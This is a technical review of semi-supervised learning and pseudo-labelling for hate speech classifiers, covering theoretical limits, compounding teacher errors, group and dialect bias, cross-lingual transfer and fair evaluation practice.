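| 1 | 30.9% | 196 | 278 |
| 2 (the worked example) | 15.9% | 10 | 17 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Unlabelled posts help most when the classes are far apart. *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (2019) finds that labels can almost be ignored in that case. But a supervised model also does well on such classes, so unlabelled posts have less error to remove. Hateful and merely offensive posts are probably closer to the top of the table, where one label is as useful as hundreds of unlabelled posts.

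Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023), in *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, worked out what the two kinds of data can achieve together. In their model, each class mean is a distance s from the midpoint. For a given s, the lowest excess error that any method can guarantee is proportional to

d / (s × n_l + s³ × n_u)

where n_l and n_u are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled posts. Dividing by the supervised rate, d/(s × n_l), gives the share of the supervised model's excess error that remains:

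n_l / (n_l + s² × n_u)

If s is 0.5 and 8,000 posts are split as in the SemiMemes experiment on MAMI, the remaining share is 17 per cent with 400 labels, 31 per cent with 800 and 63 per cent with 2,400. These figures ignore constant factors, but they show that the benefit fades as labels are added and the unlabelled pool shrinks. The dimension d cancels out because it makes the boundary harder to estimate from either kind of data.

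Țifrea and colleagues also proved that, as data grows, no method's error falls at a faster rate than that of the better of two simple strategies. One trains on the labels alone, and the other finds the boundary from the unlabelled pool and uses the labels only to name the two sides. Combining the two strategies can still reduce the error by a constant factor. On real datasets, a weighted average of the two boundaries beat both strategies, and so did self-training. On simulated data, the weighted average helped most when neither kind of data was clearly more informative.

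A later result shows that combining labelled and unlabelled data can help more when only a few features matter, as when hatefulness depends on a handful of words. Azar and Nadler (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Sparse Gaussian Classification*, identify a range of label counts and unlabelled pool sizes where an efficient method using both kinds of data succeeds. Under a standard conjecture about computational difficulty, any efficient method using only one kind would fail there. For example, when k of the p features are relevant, k = p^0.4, and the unlabelled pool grows like k^1.5, the unlabelled data cuts the number of labels needed by a third.

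### When the labelled posts reveal the groups by themselves

The two-class example assumes the team knows the general shape of each class. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, assume only that posts form groups and that the right answer varies smoothly within each group. Unlabelled data then helps if the gap between groups is too narrow to detect from the labelled set but wide enough to detect from the pool.

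In a square with sides of length 1, for instance, 100 labelled posts are about 0.1 apart and 10,000 unlabelled posts are about 0.01 apart, so only the unlabelled posts can reveal a gap of 0.03. With about 1,100 labelled posts, the spacing falls to 0.03, so the labelled posts can reveal the gap too and the unlabelled posts no longer give an advantage. In higher dimensions, it takes more labelled posts to reach this point, and the unlabelled pool has to be larger as well. A spacing of 0.5 takes 4 posts in two dimensions but about 1,000 in ten.

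Some posts lie outside every cluster, perhaps including angry posts that are neither typical hate nor typical banter. *High-dimensional Semi-supervised Classification via the Fermat Distance* (2026) cites a 2007 proof that unlabelled data cannot reduce the error there, because the cluster assumption applies only within clusters.

Unlabelled data may also bring no gain at any label count. *A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) generalises earlier proofs that unlabelled data cannot improve a linear model whose form is correct. Such a model describes only how the label depends on the post and assumes nothing about which posts are common. The unlabelled pool helps in the worked example because the team assumes that each class follows a normal distribution.

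### Learning curves flatten

As the label savings on MAMI suggested, a classifier's score often rises by a similar amount each time the number of labels doubles. Suppose each doubling adds 5 points and a pool of unlabelled data is worth 400 extra labels. The pool adds 5 points to a set of 400 labels, 2.9 points to a set of 800 and 1.1 points to a set of 2,400. The gain shrinks because 400 extra labels are a smaller proportional increase for a larger set.

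If the pool instead doubled the effective number of labels at every size, the gain would stay at 5 points until the curve levelled off. Ben-David and colleagues (2008) prove a limit on such savings in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*. For simple classifiers on a line and a smooth distribution of posts, complete knowledge of that distribution can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than a constant factor, such as 2. They don't assume that the distribution is related to the labels, so a strong cluster structure could allow larger savings.

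### Disagreement limits the score

Disagreement among annotators is one reason the curve levels off. In *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* (2021), 85 per cent of comments drew some form of disagreement. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators would call a certain post hateful. A panel of three would reach a "hateful" majority 65 per cent of the time, so a classifier could match the panel on such posts at most 65 per cent of the time on average. If a fifth of posts were like this and everyone agreed about the rest, the highest possible accuracy would be about 93 per cent, however many labels or unlabelled posts the team had.

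Random errors in the test labels also make real gains look smaller. If 10 per cent of the labels in a two-class test set are flipped at random, a true gain of 3 points in accuracy appears as 2.4.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, measured how far a single answer per comment can satisfy people who disagree. They estimated each annotator's stable opinion, setting aside slips and inconsistencies, and compared predictions with these individual opinions instead of a majority label. On a toxicity task where models had reached AUROCs of up to 0.95, even a classifier that predicted every majority label correctly would score only 0.73 by this measure. This suggests that some improvements on the tests in the earlier tables would matter little to users, although it doesn't set a ceiling for those scores, because most of them use one agreed label per post.

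Noisy training labels may increase the gain from unlabelled data when labels are few, because they slow the supervised model's progress.

### A teacher's mistakes do not average out

The teacher's systematic mistakes also limit pseudo-labels. In the worked example, a teacher trained on 10 labels typically misses the best boundary by about 0.3. If the teacher puts the boundary at 0.3 and a student learns to reproduce its labels for the pool, the student also ends up at 0.3, with an excess error of 1.1 points, whether the pool has a thousand posts or a million. Random mistakes would have cancelled out if they were equally common on both sides.

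A student that recomputes the class averages can do better, because the averages also depend on the shape of the pool. With a large pool, its boundary moves from 0.3 to 0.17 after one round and 0.10 after two. McLachlan proved in 1975 that this procedure converges to the best boundary if the classes have equal, known shares and the pool is unlimited. But McLachlan and Ahfock point out that it generally converges to the wrong boundary when the shares are unequal, as they are for hate speech.

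Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, studied repeated self-training in linear regression with more features than examples. Each student trains only on its teacher's predictions. Every round removes some of the random error that came from noisy labels, but it also loses some of the true pattern. Their formulas give the following errors for one invented case, with twice as many features as examples and most of the variation in one direction:

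| Variance of the label noise | Before self-training | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 1.16 |

When the labels are noisy, two rounds of training on the model's own labels cut the error by more than 40 per cent. When the noise is a tenth as large, roughly what averaging ten annotators' labels per example would achieve, even one round makes the model worse because there is little random error to remove. Mixing human labels into each round, as most of the hate speech experiments do, should make the model's decline smaller.

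The same limit applies to a fixed outside teacher, such as a large language model. Zhou (2026), in *Black-Box Assisted Regression*, proves that once there are enough labels, what can be learned from the labelled data matters more than the teacher's accuracy. In one simulation, a model trained from scratch had a squared error of 0.19 with 20 labels and 0.03 with 50. A teacher with a constant error of 0.01 is therefore ahead by 0.18 with 20 labels but by only 0.02 with 50. These results are about predicting numbers, but a language model that consistently misreads a team's definition of hate should cause a similar problem.

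### When the gain grows or persists

More labels also produce a better teacher, so the gain from pseudo-labels can rise before it falls. In Shi and colleagues' comparison on news topics, FixMatch scored 9 points below the supervised-only baseline with 40 labels and 0.8 points above it with 200. *Efficiency-Aware Computational Intelligence for Resource-Constrained Manufacturing Toward Edge-Ready Deployment* (2025) reports a similar threshold on factory data, where pseudo-labels didn't work well with fewer than about 250 labelled samples. The threshold for hate speech could be very different.

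A teacher can improve without more labels. Zhang and colleagues combined pseudo-labels from several pretrained models, each fine-tuned in several ways, and self-training on them beat existing semi-supervised methods on most of the tasks they tested.

The gain can also persist if the unlabelled pool covers language that the labelled set lacks. Suppose a team finds posts to label by searching for slurs, but 10 per cent of hateful posts on the platform use coded phrases instead. Labelling ten times as many search results will add few of those phrases. Unlabelled posts from the whole platform contain them, sometimes alongside familiar slurs. Leite and colleagues found small gains on OLID with every label in use, which is consistent with this explanation because OLID was collected by keyword and their unlabelled pool was not. But the experiment didn't test whether new vocabulary caused the gains.

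Singh and colleagues found a theoretical case in which the advantage of unlabelled data never disappears. Where two groups of posts overlap, the overlap can form a separate region with a different density. A learner given the edges of that region improves faster with each new label than any learner without them. But the pool of unlabelled posts must be much larger than n^(2d), where n is the number of labels and d the number of dimensions. For 100 labels in two dimensions, n^(2d) is 100 million, so this is unlikely to help with real text.

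Which posts moderators leave unlabelled can also be informative. If they skip the posts they find hardest, the skipped posts cluster around the boundary and help to locate it. Wang, Wu and McLachlan (2026), in *Learning from Uncertainty-dependent Missing Labels for Semi-supervised Classification*, show that a partly labelled set of this kind can sometimes be more informative than the same set fully labelled but with no record of which posts were hard. To benefit, the team has to model how difficulty affects skipping. If moderators skip posts for other reasons, such as length or language, that model could be badly wrong.

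## When do pseudo-labels make a classifier worse?

In some experiments, a student trained on pseudo-labelled posts as well as the human labels performs worse than a model trained on the human labels alone. This usually happens because the teacher makes the same kind of mistake on many posts, so the student learns from many wrong examples and has few correct ones to outweigh them.

### How one mistake grows over two rounds

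Suppose a team finds its labelled posts by searching for hostile phrases. Ten of these posts contain the word "gay", and eight of those are hateful. The unlabelled pool is an ordinary sample of the platform's posts, and only 50 of the 1,000 that contain the word are hateful. Most of the rest resemble "my gay brother got married on Saturday".

The teacher has learned to treat the word itself as a sign of hate. In the first round, 240 of the 1,000 posts pass the confidence threshold as hateful, but only 40 of them are hateful. Another 20 pass as harmless. The student then becomes the teacher for the second round, in which 510 more posts pass as hateful, including the 10 remaining hateful posts, and 10 more pass as harmless.

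| Training posts with the word | Total | Labelled hateful | Truly hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 10 | 8 (80 per cent) | 8 |
| After round 1 | 270 | 248 (92 per cent) | 48 |
| After round 2 | 790 | 758 (96 per cent) | 58 |

Two of the first teacher's ten examples with the word were harmless, which gave it some evidence that the word can be innocent. After two rounds of pseudo-labeling, the training data also includes 700 examples with the word that are wrongly labeled harmful.

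The team may not notice the problem if its validation posts came from the same searches. Most validation posts containing the word would then be hateful too, and the student's score may even rise. Wang and colleagues used a loop for memes that keeps a batch of pseudo-labels only if the score on a labelled development set improves. Here, that loop could keep all 700.

False negatives also accumulate. If the teacher labels hateful posts without slurs as harmless with high confidence, each round adds more of them to the training set with that label.

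### Some groups of posts can lose while the average gains

Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, worked out when this kind of error outweighs the benefit of extra data. They treat the student as a model trained on a partly mislabelled dataset. Leaving aside errors that no classifier could avoid, their upper limit on the student's error is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

η + √(2 ln(4/δ) / N)

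Here N is the total number of training posts, human-labelled and pseudo-labelled, and η is the share of them with wrong labels. For a model trained on N_L human labels alone, the limit is √(2 ln(4/δ) / N_L). Adding the pseudo-labelled posts makes the square root smaller but adds η to the limit. By this comparison, pseudo-labels do harm if η exceeds the difference between the two square roots.

With δ set to 0.05, adding 950 pseudo-labels to a group of posts with 50 human labels lowers the square root from 0.42 to 0.09, so the pool helps unless more than about a third of the labels are wrong. Adding 9,500 pseudo-labels to 500 human labels lowers it only from 0.13 to 0.03, and the benefit disappears if 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. These are limits on the error, not predictions, so the exact percentages mean little, but they show why a teacher has to be more accurate when there are more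 human labels.

The same calculation applies separately to each group of posts. If the teacher is accurate on one group and poor on another, training on the pseudo-labeled pool can make the classifier better on the first group and worse on the second.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on Jigsaw Toxicity, a collection of online comments that records which identities each comment mentions. For each group, they calculated the gain in accuracy as a percentage of the gap between the supervised-only baseline and the fully supervised ceiling. A negative number in the table means semi-supervised training made the classifier worse on that group.

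| Comments | 400 labels, nothing balanced | 400 labels, labelled set balanced | 400 labels, both sets balanced | 800 labels, both sets balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, mention Asian people | 24.7 | 28.2 | 28.6 | 13.0 |
| Toxic, mention Black people | 21.8 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Toxic, mention Latin people | 28.2 | 25.2 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| Toxic, mention white people | −9.6 | 33.9 | 40.6 | 24.0 |
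| Harmless, mention Asian people | 27.3 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 3.9 |
| Harmless, mention Black people | −8.3 | −11.3 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Harmless, mention Latin people | −13.8 | −10.4 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
| Harmless, mention white people | 29.5 | 3.7 | −7.4 | 20.0 |

In the first column, the classifier flagged more of the comments that mention Black or Latin people, both toxic and harmless, so it caught more toxicity but raised more false alarms. For comments that mention white people, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more toxicity. This is what one would expect if the teacher had linked some identities with toxicity and the student had learned the link more strongly.

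Balancing only the labelled comments did not remove the extra false alarms. Balancing the unlabelled pool as well removed them for Black and Latin people but produced a smaller loss on harmless comments about white people. With 800 labels, every group gained. To balance the pool on a real platform, a team would first have to determine which identities each unlabelled post mentions.

The percentages may make small changes in accuracy look large. If the gap for a group is 5 points of accuracy, a result of −8.3% is a loss of about 0.4 points. Zhu and colleagues also describe these tests as preliminary.

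#### Civil Comments in WILDS 2.0

A larger test found no clear effect on worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy across groups of comments defined by the identities they mention. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) introduced WILDS 2.0, which adds unlabelled data to eight datasets where the test data differs from the training data. One is a version of Civil Comments with 448,000 labelled and 1.55 million unlabelled comments. Standard deviations over repeated runs are in brackets.

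| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No unlabelled data | 89.8 (0.8) | 66.6 (1.6) |
| Pseudo-labels, by Lee's method | 90.3 (0.5) | 66.9 (2.6) |
| Continued pretraining | 89.4 (1.2) | 65.7 (2.3) |
| Human labels for the extra comments too | 89.9 (0.1) | 69.4 (0.6) |

Pseudo-labels raised worst-group accuracy by 0.3 points and continued pretraining lowered it by 0.9, but both changes were well within the variation between runs. Labels were plentiful here, so there was little reason to expect a gain. Even real labels on the extra comments raised worst-group accuracy by less than 3 points, so a shortage of labels evidently explains only a small part of the 23-point gap between average and worst-group accuracy.

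#### Dialect

Teacher models can also misjudge text because of its dialect. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, and all five classifiers flagged tweets in African American English more often than tweets in Standard American English. Comparing only tweets that contained the same keyword usually narrowed the difference but didn't remove it.

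Part of this bias comes from the human labels. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites work in which models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive when it was in African American English. Annotators in the same work were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its probable dialect.

Any of these classifiers would pass on its bias if a team used it as a teacher. Neither the 2019 experiments nor the evidence in the 2026 review addresses whether retraining makes the bias larger. The Jigsaw results come closest, but they concern the people a comment mentions rather than its author's dialect.

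One possible fix is to measure the teacher's bias on the human-labelled posts and subtract it. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) tests a method of this type on synthetic data, where the task is to predict a number and the pseudo-labels are too high or too low for one of two groups. Given each example's group, the method matched or beat the other methods tested at every level of bias, and its advantage grew with the bias. A hate speech team would need enough human labels from each group to estimate the correction, and it lacks them for small groups.

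### The share of hate in the pool

In *Unraveling the Dynamics of Semi-Supervised Hate Speech Detection*, Ludwig, Alves Pinto and colleagues (2024) varied the make-up of the unlabelled pool to see when pseudo-labels help. They used about 31,000 English comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, each with a hate score between −8 and 6, and counted those above 0 as hate speech. They kept the labels of 200 comments, half of them hateful, and drew the unlabelled pools from the rest.

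The classifier was XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 200 labels gave an F1 of 0.67. Two-stage fine-tuning, which first trains the model to represent comments of the same class similarly, reached 0.69, and the resulting model served as the teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning on all 31,000 labels scored 0.76, so the pool could add at most about 7 points to the teacher's score.

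One study compared a confidence threshold of 0.8 with a class-share rule that takes the top 10 per cent of each predicted class. With random pools of 200 to 20,000 comments, larger pools produced better student models.

#### Varying the share from 10 to 90 per cent

Next, Ludwig and colleagues fixed the pool at 1,000 comments and varied the share that was hateful. The threshold rule gave fairly steady results when 10 to 50 per cent of the comments were hateful. Above 50 per cent, its score dropped, and at some shares it fell below the baseline.

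The teacher's bias towards "normal" explains much of this. The teacher had trained on equal numbers of hateful and normal comments, but its "normal" predictions were more common, more confident and more often right. As hateful comments replace normal ones in the pool, fewer labels therefore pass the threshold, and more of those are wrong.

A hypothetical teacher model shows how much the mixture alone can change. Suppose 60 per cent of normal comments pass the threshold, and the teacher labels 95 per cent of those correctly. Only 30 per cent of hateful comments pass, and it labels a third of those "normal".

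| Hateful share of 1,000 comments | Pseudo-labels accepted | Correct | "Normal" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 570 | 94 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 450 | 86 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 330 | 72 per cent | 61 per cent |

The teacher is the same in every row, but in the last one most of the examples it labels "normal" are hate speech. In the middle of the range, a better balance between the two classes can make up for the lower accuracy. Ludwig and colleagues think this is why the threshold rule held steady up to 50 per cent.

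The class-share rule did best when half the pool was hateful and worse when the hateful share was higher or lower. The rule always accepts about 100 of 1,000 comments, and the accuracy of its labels barely changed, but the hateful share of the accepted comments ranged from under 40 per cent to nearly 60. Ludwig and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to this imbalance.

#### Varying the severity

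In the last experiment, 30 per cent of the pool was hateful, and the researchers chose the hateful comments from one severity band at a time (0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3, or above 3). The teacher was not noticeably more confident about the most severe comments, although one would expect them to be the easiest to recognise. The threshold rule did slightly worse as severity rose because it accepted fewer comments. The class-share rule improved because the teacher mistook fewer of the severe comments for normal ones. The threshold rule still scored higher in every band, probably because it accepted more comments overall.

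#### How far the advice carries

Ludwig and colleagues recommend a threshold when the labelled and unlabelled posts come from the same domain, for instance when the hate has the same targets, and the class-share rule when the domains differ. A team that isn't sure can plot a histogram of the teacher's probabilities and use a threshold if many are high. Ludwig and colleagues also suggest adding hateful posts from public or synthetic datasets to the pool, because few randomly chosen posts are hateful.

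The experiments didn't test the advice about different domains, because every pool came from the same dataset as the labels. The researchers inferred how the rules would behave on a new domain from how they behaved on different mixtures. They also chose the threshold and the class share in preliminary tests and kept both fixed in the main experiments. A class share of 30 per cent would have meant accepting about 300 comments instead of 100, which might have closed the gap between the rules.

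The lowest hateful share was 10 per cent, far above the 0.29 per cent that Tonneau and colleagues found in random tweets. At that lower rate, a pool of 1,000 posts would contain about three hateful ones. Adding hateful posts from other datasets would fix the shortage, but it would make the pool less representative of the platform, and those datasets often define hate differently.

### A pool from another source

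A very strict confidence threshold doesn't prevent wrong pseudo-labels when the unlabeled pool is unfamiliar to the classifier. Jin and Wilhelm set theirs at 0.995, but human reviewers kept only 282 of the 822 memes pseudo-labeled "hateful". Their full results also include a comparison with 328 memes that an earlier competition team had picked by hand from the same collection. Each table cell gives AUROC under the two training configurations.

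| Added to the Hateful Memes training set | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.6; 72.9 | 75.2; 76.8 |
| 328 hand-picked memes | 74.1; 74.6 | 76.9; 78.5 |
| The 328 and 1,534 pseudo-labelled memes | 75.0; 75.3 | 75.9; 77.8 |
| The 328 and the 282 that survived review | 75.1; 73.5 | 76.6; 74.3 |

The hand-picked memes raised the test score by 1.6 points in both configurations, so the collection did contain useful examples, but the model's selection missed them. Unlike a person, who can pick a meme because it is instructive, a confidence threshold picks memes that the model already classifies with high confidence.

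The pseudo-labelled memes raised validation AUROC by 0.9 and 0.7 points but lowered test AUROC, so a team that relied on validation AUROC would have kept them. Validation accuracy fell by 2.2 and 4.3 points, which was a warning sign, though differences this small are weak evidence in either direction.

Sagawa and colleagues found a larger split of this kind outside hate speech, in a WILDS dataset for detecting tumours in tissue images. The labelled images come from several hospitals and the unlabelled images from a new one. Lee's pseudo-labels raised accuracy at the original hospitals from 90.6 to 91.3 per cent but lowered it at the new hospital from 82.0 to 67.7 per cent.

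Another method, Noisy Student, raised accuracy at the new hospital to 86.7%. Noisy Student trains the teacher fully before it labels anything and updates the labels only occasionally, whereas Lee's method recalculates them at every step from the start. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that this constant updating caused the drop in accuracy. Scores at the new hospital varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 7 to 8 points for the baseline and Lee's method, but a 14-point drop is hard to attribute to that variation alone.

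### From English to other languages

Most labelled hate speech is in English, so a team working in another language may have no labels. The team can train a teacher model on labelled English posts, use it to label posts in the target language, and train a student model on those pseudo-labelled posts. The teacher usually starts from a model pretrained on many languages, which represents a sentence and its translation in similar ways.

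*Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection with Pseudo-Label Fine-Tuning* (Zia, Castro and colleagues, 2022) reports the most encouraging result. With English as the source and six target languages in three scripts, its method improved macro-F1 by 7.6 per cent on average over earlier models that also used no labels in the target language. Because the comparison is with other people's models, the pseudo-labels may not account for the whole gain. The average gain also doesn't rule out a loss in one of the languages.

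#### German tweets with almost no hate left

A teacher model can mislabel most of the hateful posts it is given. In *Label modification and bootstrapping for zero-shot cross-lingual hate speech detection*, Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues (2023) trained three models on English posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and used their majority vote to label German tweets. The vote missed 573 of the 607 tweets that annotators had labelled hateful. It also labelled 42 harmless tweets as hateful, so more than half of its 76 hateful labels were wrong.

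They then continued training each model on these labels. In a second experiment, they used machine-labelled German posts from Stormfront instead. The test set contained 3,532 German tweets, 773 of them hateful.

| Model | Measure | English labels only | With German tweets | With German forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | F1, hateful class | 33.1 | 0 | 0 |
| CNN | Macro-F1 | 40.1 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
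| BiLSTM | F1, hateful class | 14.4 | 17.5 | 14.3 |
| BiLSTM | Macro-F1 | 48.3 | 48.8 | 48.4 |
| Multilingual BERT | F1, hateful class | 22.4 | 23.6 | 17.0 |
| Multilingual BERT | Macro-F1 | 50.5 | 51.2 | 47.9 |

After training on the pseudo-labels, the CNN never flagged anything, yet its macro-F1 rose by almost four points. It had previously flagged most harmless tweets by mistake, and the improvement on that class outweighed its failure to detect any hateful tweets. Judged by macro-F1 alone, pseudo-labels appeared to help the CNN more than the other models. Bigoulaeva and colleagues gave the hateful class up to 99 times the weight of the harmless one in the loss, but the CNN still never predicted it.

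Multilingual BERT gained 0.7 points from the tweets, which means it caught about 117 of the 773 hateful test tweets instead of 110. With the forum posts it caught only about 78. Bigoulaeva and colleagues suggest that the forum posts did worse because they differ in style from the test tweets and because a slightly smaller share of them were labeled hateful.

The experiment did use some German labels, because the team chose the training settings using 809 labelled German tweets. A team without German labels would have had no reliable way to notice that the CNN had stopped working.

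An English-trained teacher can also label harmless posts as hateful. Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, found that such models wrongly treat taboo interjections in other languages as signs of hate, although people use them to express annoyance or surprise. If such an interjection is common, thousands of harmless posts could receive the same wrong pseudo-label.

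#### Comments that mix languages

Commenters in southern India often mix English with Tamil, Malayalam or Kannada and type all of it in Latin letters. Hande, Puranik and colleagues (2021) started with labelled comments like these in *Offensive Language Identification in Low-resourced Code-mixed Dravidian languages using Pseudo-labeling*. They converted each comment into the script of its Indian language, pseudo-labelled the converted copies, and trained on both the originals and the copies.

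| Language | Approximate comments in the dataset | Earlier best, weighted F1 | With pseudo-labelled copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 44,000 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Malayalam | 20,000 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Kannada | 7,700 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The method beat the earlier best only in Tamil, which started with the most labels. Hande and colleagues report that most of their models did better on the combined data than on the original comments alone. But changing the script shouldn't change whether a comment is offensive, so the human labels already applied to the copies, and reusing them would have avoided the teacher model's mistakes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the value of adding a second script than about the value of unlabelled comments.

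### Datasets with different categories

Even within English, datasets divide hate speech into different categories, so labels from one may not fit another. Jin, Wanner and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets*, tried to do without human labels altogether, using a method called X-Class that starts from nothing but the name of each category:

1. Starting from a name such as "muslim", it finds words that the unlabelled posts use in similar ways and adds them to the category.
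2. It groups the posts around the categories and gives each post a pseudo-label.
3. It trains BERT on the most confident half of each category.

The task was easier than detecting hate, because every post was known to be hateful and the model only had to identify the target. One dataset, which the paper calls Waseem, contains tweets labelled sexist or racist. The other, SBIC, contains posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites about six target groups: women, Black, Jewish, LGBT, Muslim and Asian people.

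On the Waseem test tweets, BERT trained on SBIC's human labels had a macro-F1 of 93.2. X-Class scored 96.2 using unlabelled Waseem tweets and the two category names, so unlabelled posts from the target dataset were more useful than labelled posts from another dataset. Training on labelled Waseem tweets gave a higher score still, 98.0.

That version of X-Class kept a pseudo-label only if two methods produced the same label. Jin and colleagues added this check because the original grouping step tended to pull rare categories towards common ones. The check raised macro-F1 in every comparison.

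X-Class did worse in the reverse direction. When it learned SBIC's six categories from unlabelled Waseem tweets, its macro-F1 on SBIC was 58.3, compared with 76.6 when it learned from SBIC's own unlabelled posts. It still did about as well on women and on Black, Jewish and Muslim people, but much worse on Asian and LGBT people. The word "Asian" occurs only four times in the Waseem training tweets, always before "women" or "girls", so the keywords for that category were off-topic. The keywords for LGBT people were mostly sexual vulgarities, which led the model to confuse that category with women.

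Jin and colleagues then supplied category descriptions learned from SBIC but kept the Waseem tweets as the pool. Accuracy rose from 69.8 to 75.1 per cent because the classifier did better on the common categories. The pool still had almost no posts about Asian people, and the classifier assigned no test posts to that category.

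## When is unlabelled data a better buy than more labels?

A team that wants a better classifier can pay for more labels or spend time and computing power on a method that uses its unlabelled data. Published gains are a poor guide to this choice unless the researchers compared the two options fairly.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test meets five conditions:

- The supervised-only baseline uses the same model as the semi-supervised method.
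- Both get the same tuning effort, meaning the same number of attempts to find good settings such as the learning rate.
- The researchers repeat the experiment with several random choices of labelled posts and report how much the scores vary.
- The pool and the test set contain a natural share of harmful posts, or the researchers recalculate precision for that share.
- The label count includes every post that people labelled, including the validation posts used to choose settings or to decide when to stop training.

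Few experiments on harmful content meet all five. Dinută and colleagues, for example, used one model throughout and drew three random labelled sets, but they fixed the share of harmful examples in each set at half.

Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, tested how much the measured gain from unlabelled data depends on the supervised baseline. They gave the baseline 1,000 tuning trials, the same number as each semi-supervised method. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the baseline had an error rate of 20.3 per cent. The Π-model, a form of consistency training, lowered that to 16.4 per cent, a gain of 3.9 points. An earlier paper had reported that the Π-model lowered the error rate from 34.9 to 12.4 per cent, a gain of 22.5 points. The earlier paper's weaker baseline accounts for nearly four fifths of the difference between the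 two gains.

The best semi-supervised method in the comparison had an error rate of 13.1 per cent. Pretraining the same network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and then fine-tuning it on the 4,000 labels gave 12.1 per cent without any unlabelled images. When Oliver and colleagues removed the ImageNet classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10, the error rose only to 12.9 per cent. Pretraining on ImageNet did not convincingly help with photographs of house numbers, which look very different from ImageNet photos.

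Newer pretrained models haven't changed this pattern much. In their 2025 tests on images, Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned only a small part of each pretrained model. This improved both the semi-supervised methods and training on the labels alone, and the two remained about level.

### The labels that "50 labels" leaves out

Experiments that hide labels usually keep a large validation set. The next table adds it to the training labels. Test labels are extra.

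| Study and data | Training labels | Validation labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Hateful Memes | 50; 100; 250 | 900 | 950; 1,000; 1,150 |
| Wang and colleagues, MAMI | 50; 100; 250 | 1,000 | 1,050; 1,100; 1,250 |
| Pham and colleagues, MAMI | 400; 800; 2,400 | 2,000 | 2,400; 2,800; 4,400 |
| Pham and colleagues, Hateful Memes | 425; 850; 2,550 | 500 | 925; 1,350; 3,050 |
| Dinută and colleagues, chatbot requests | 200; 2,000 | 8,557 | 8,757; 10,557 |
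| Dinută and colleagues, chatbot replies | 200; 2,000 | 3,784 | 3,984; 5,784 |
| Hakimi and colleagues, TikTok comments | 530; 3,800 | 180 | 710; 3,980 |

Wang and colleagues used their validation labels to decide when to stop training and which batches of pseudo-labels to keep. In their 50-label experiment on Hateful Memes, about 95 per cent of the human labels were in the validation set.

The validation labels could have trained the classifier instead. On Hateful Memes, supervised-only CLIP scored 69.67 with 250 labels and 75.02 with all 7,200. If the score rises by the same amount with each doubling of the labels, 950 training labels would give about 71.8, slightly more than the 71.27 that the full procedure reached with 50 training and 900 validation labels. On MAMI, the same calculation gives 67.3 for 1,050 labels, well below the procedure's 71.40. These estimates slightly overstate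 the baseline, because its measured scores also used the validation set to choose when to stop training.

Pham and colleagues relied less on validation because they always tested the model from the end of training. But on MAMI they used a different learning-rate schedule for each label ratio and don't explain how they chose the schedules. Dinută and colleagues don't state what their validation sets were for. If they tuned on the 8,557 requests, their "200-label" result used about 43 times as many labels for validation as for training.

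A small validation set has its own problem, which is that it can't separate methods whose scores are close. Oliver and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that accuracy measured on n examples is off by p or more:

chance ≤ 2 × exp(−2np²)

Keeping the chance of mismeasuring accuracy by more than one point to 5 per cent takes about 18,400 validation posts in the worst case. For a classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time, the usual normal approximation gives about 6,100. With only 100 posts, the margin of error is about plus or minus 8 points, far larger than most of the gains in the earlier tables. Comparing two methods on the same posts helps, but Oliver and colleagues still couldn't reliably rank methods on validation sets of 100 images.

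Each validation or test label also tends to cost more, because it needs several opinions. Hakimi and colleagues had one annotator label each of their 3,800 training comments, but three or six label each of the 1,200 comments for development and testing. They spread their $416 cost evenly over all 5,000 comments, but going by the hours they paid for in each phase, roughly $250 went on those 1,200.

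### Training on a few clean labels

Weak supervision uses rules to label the unlabelled data, for example by marking any post that contains a certain slur as hateful. Like pseudo-labels, these labels are cheap, but some are wrong. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) compared several such methods with ordinary fine-tuning on eight English datasets, which included news topics, reviews and question types but no harmful content.

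The methods beat the rules only when human-labelled validation sets were available. Even then, fine-tuning RoBERTa directly on the validation labels beat every method in almost every case.

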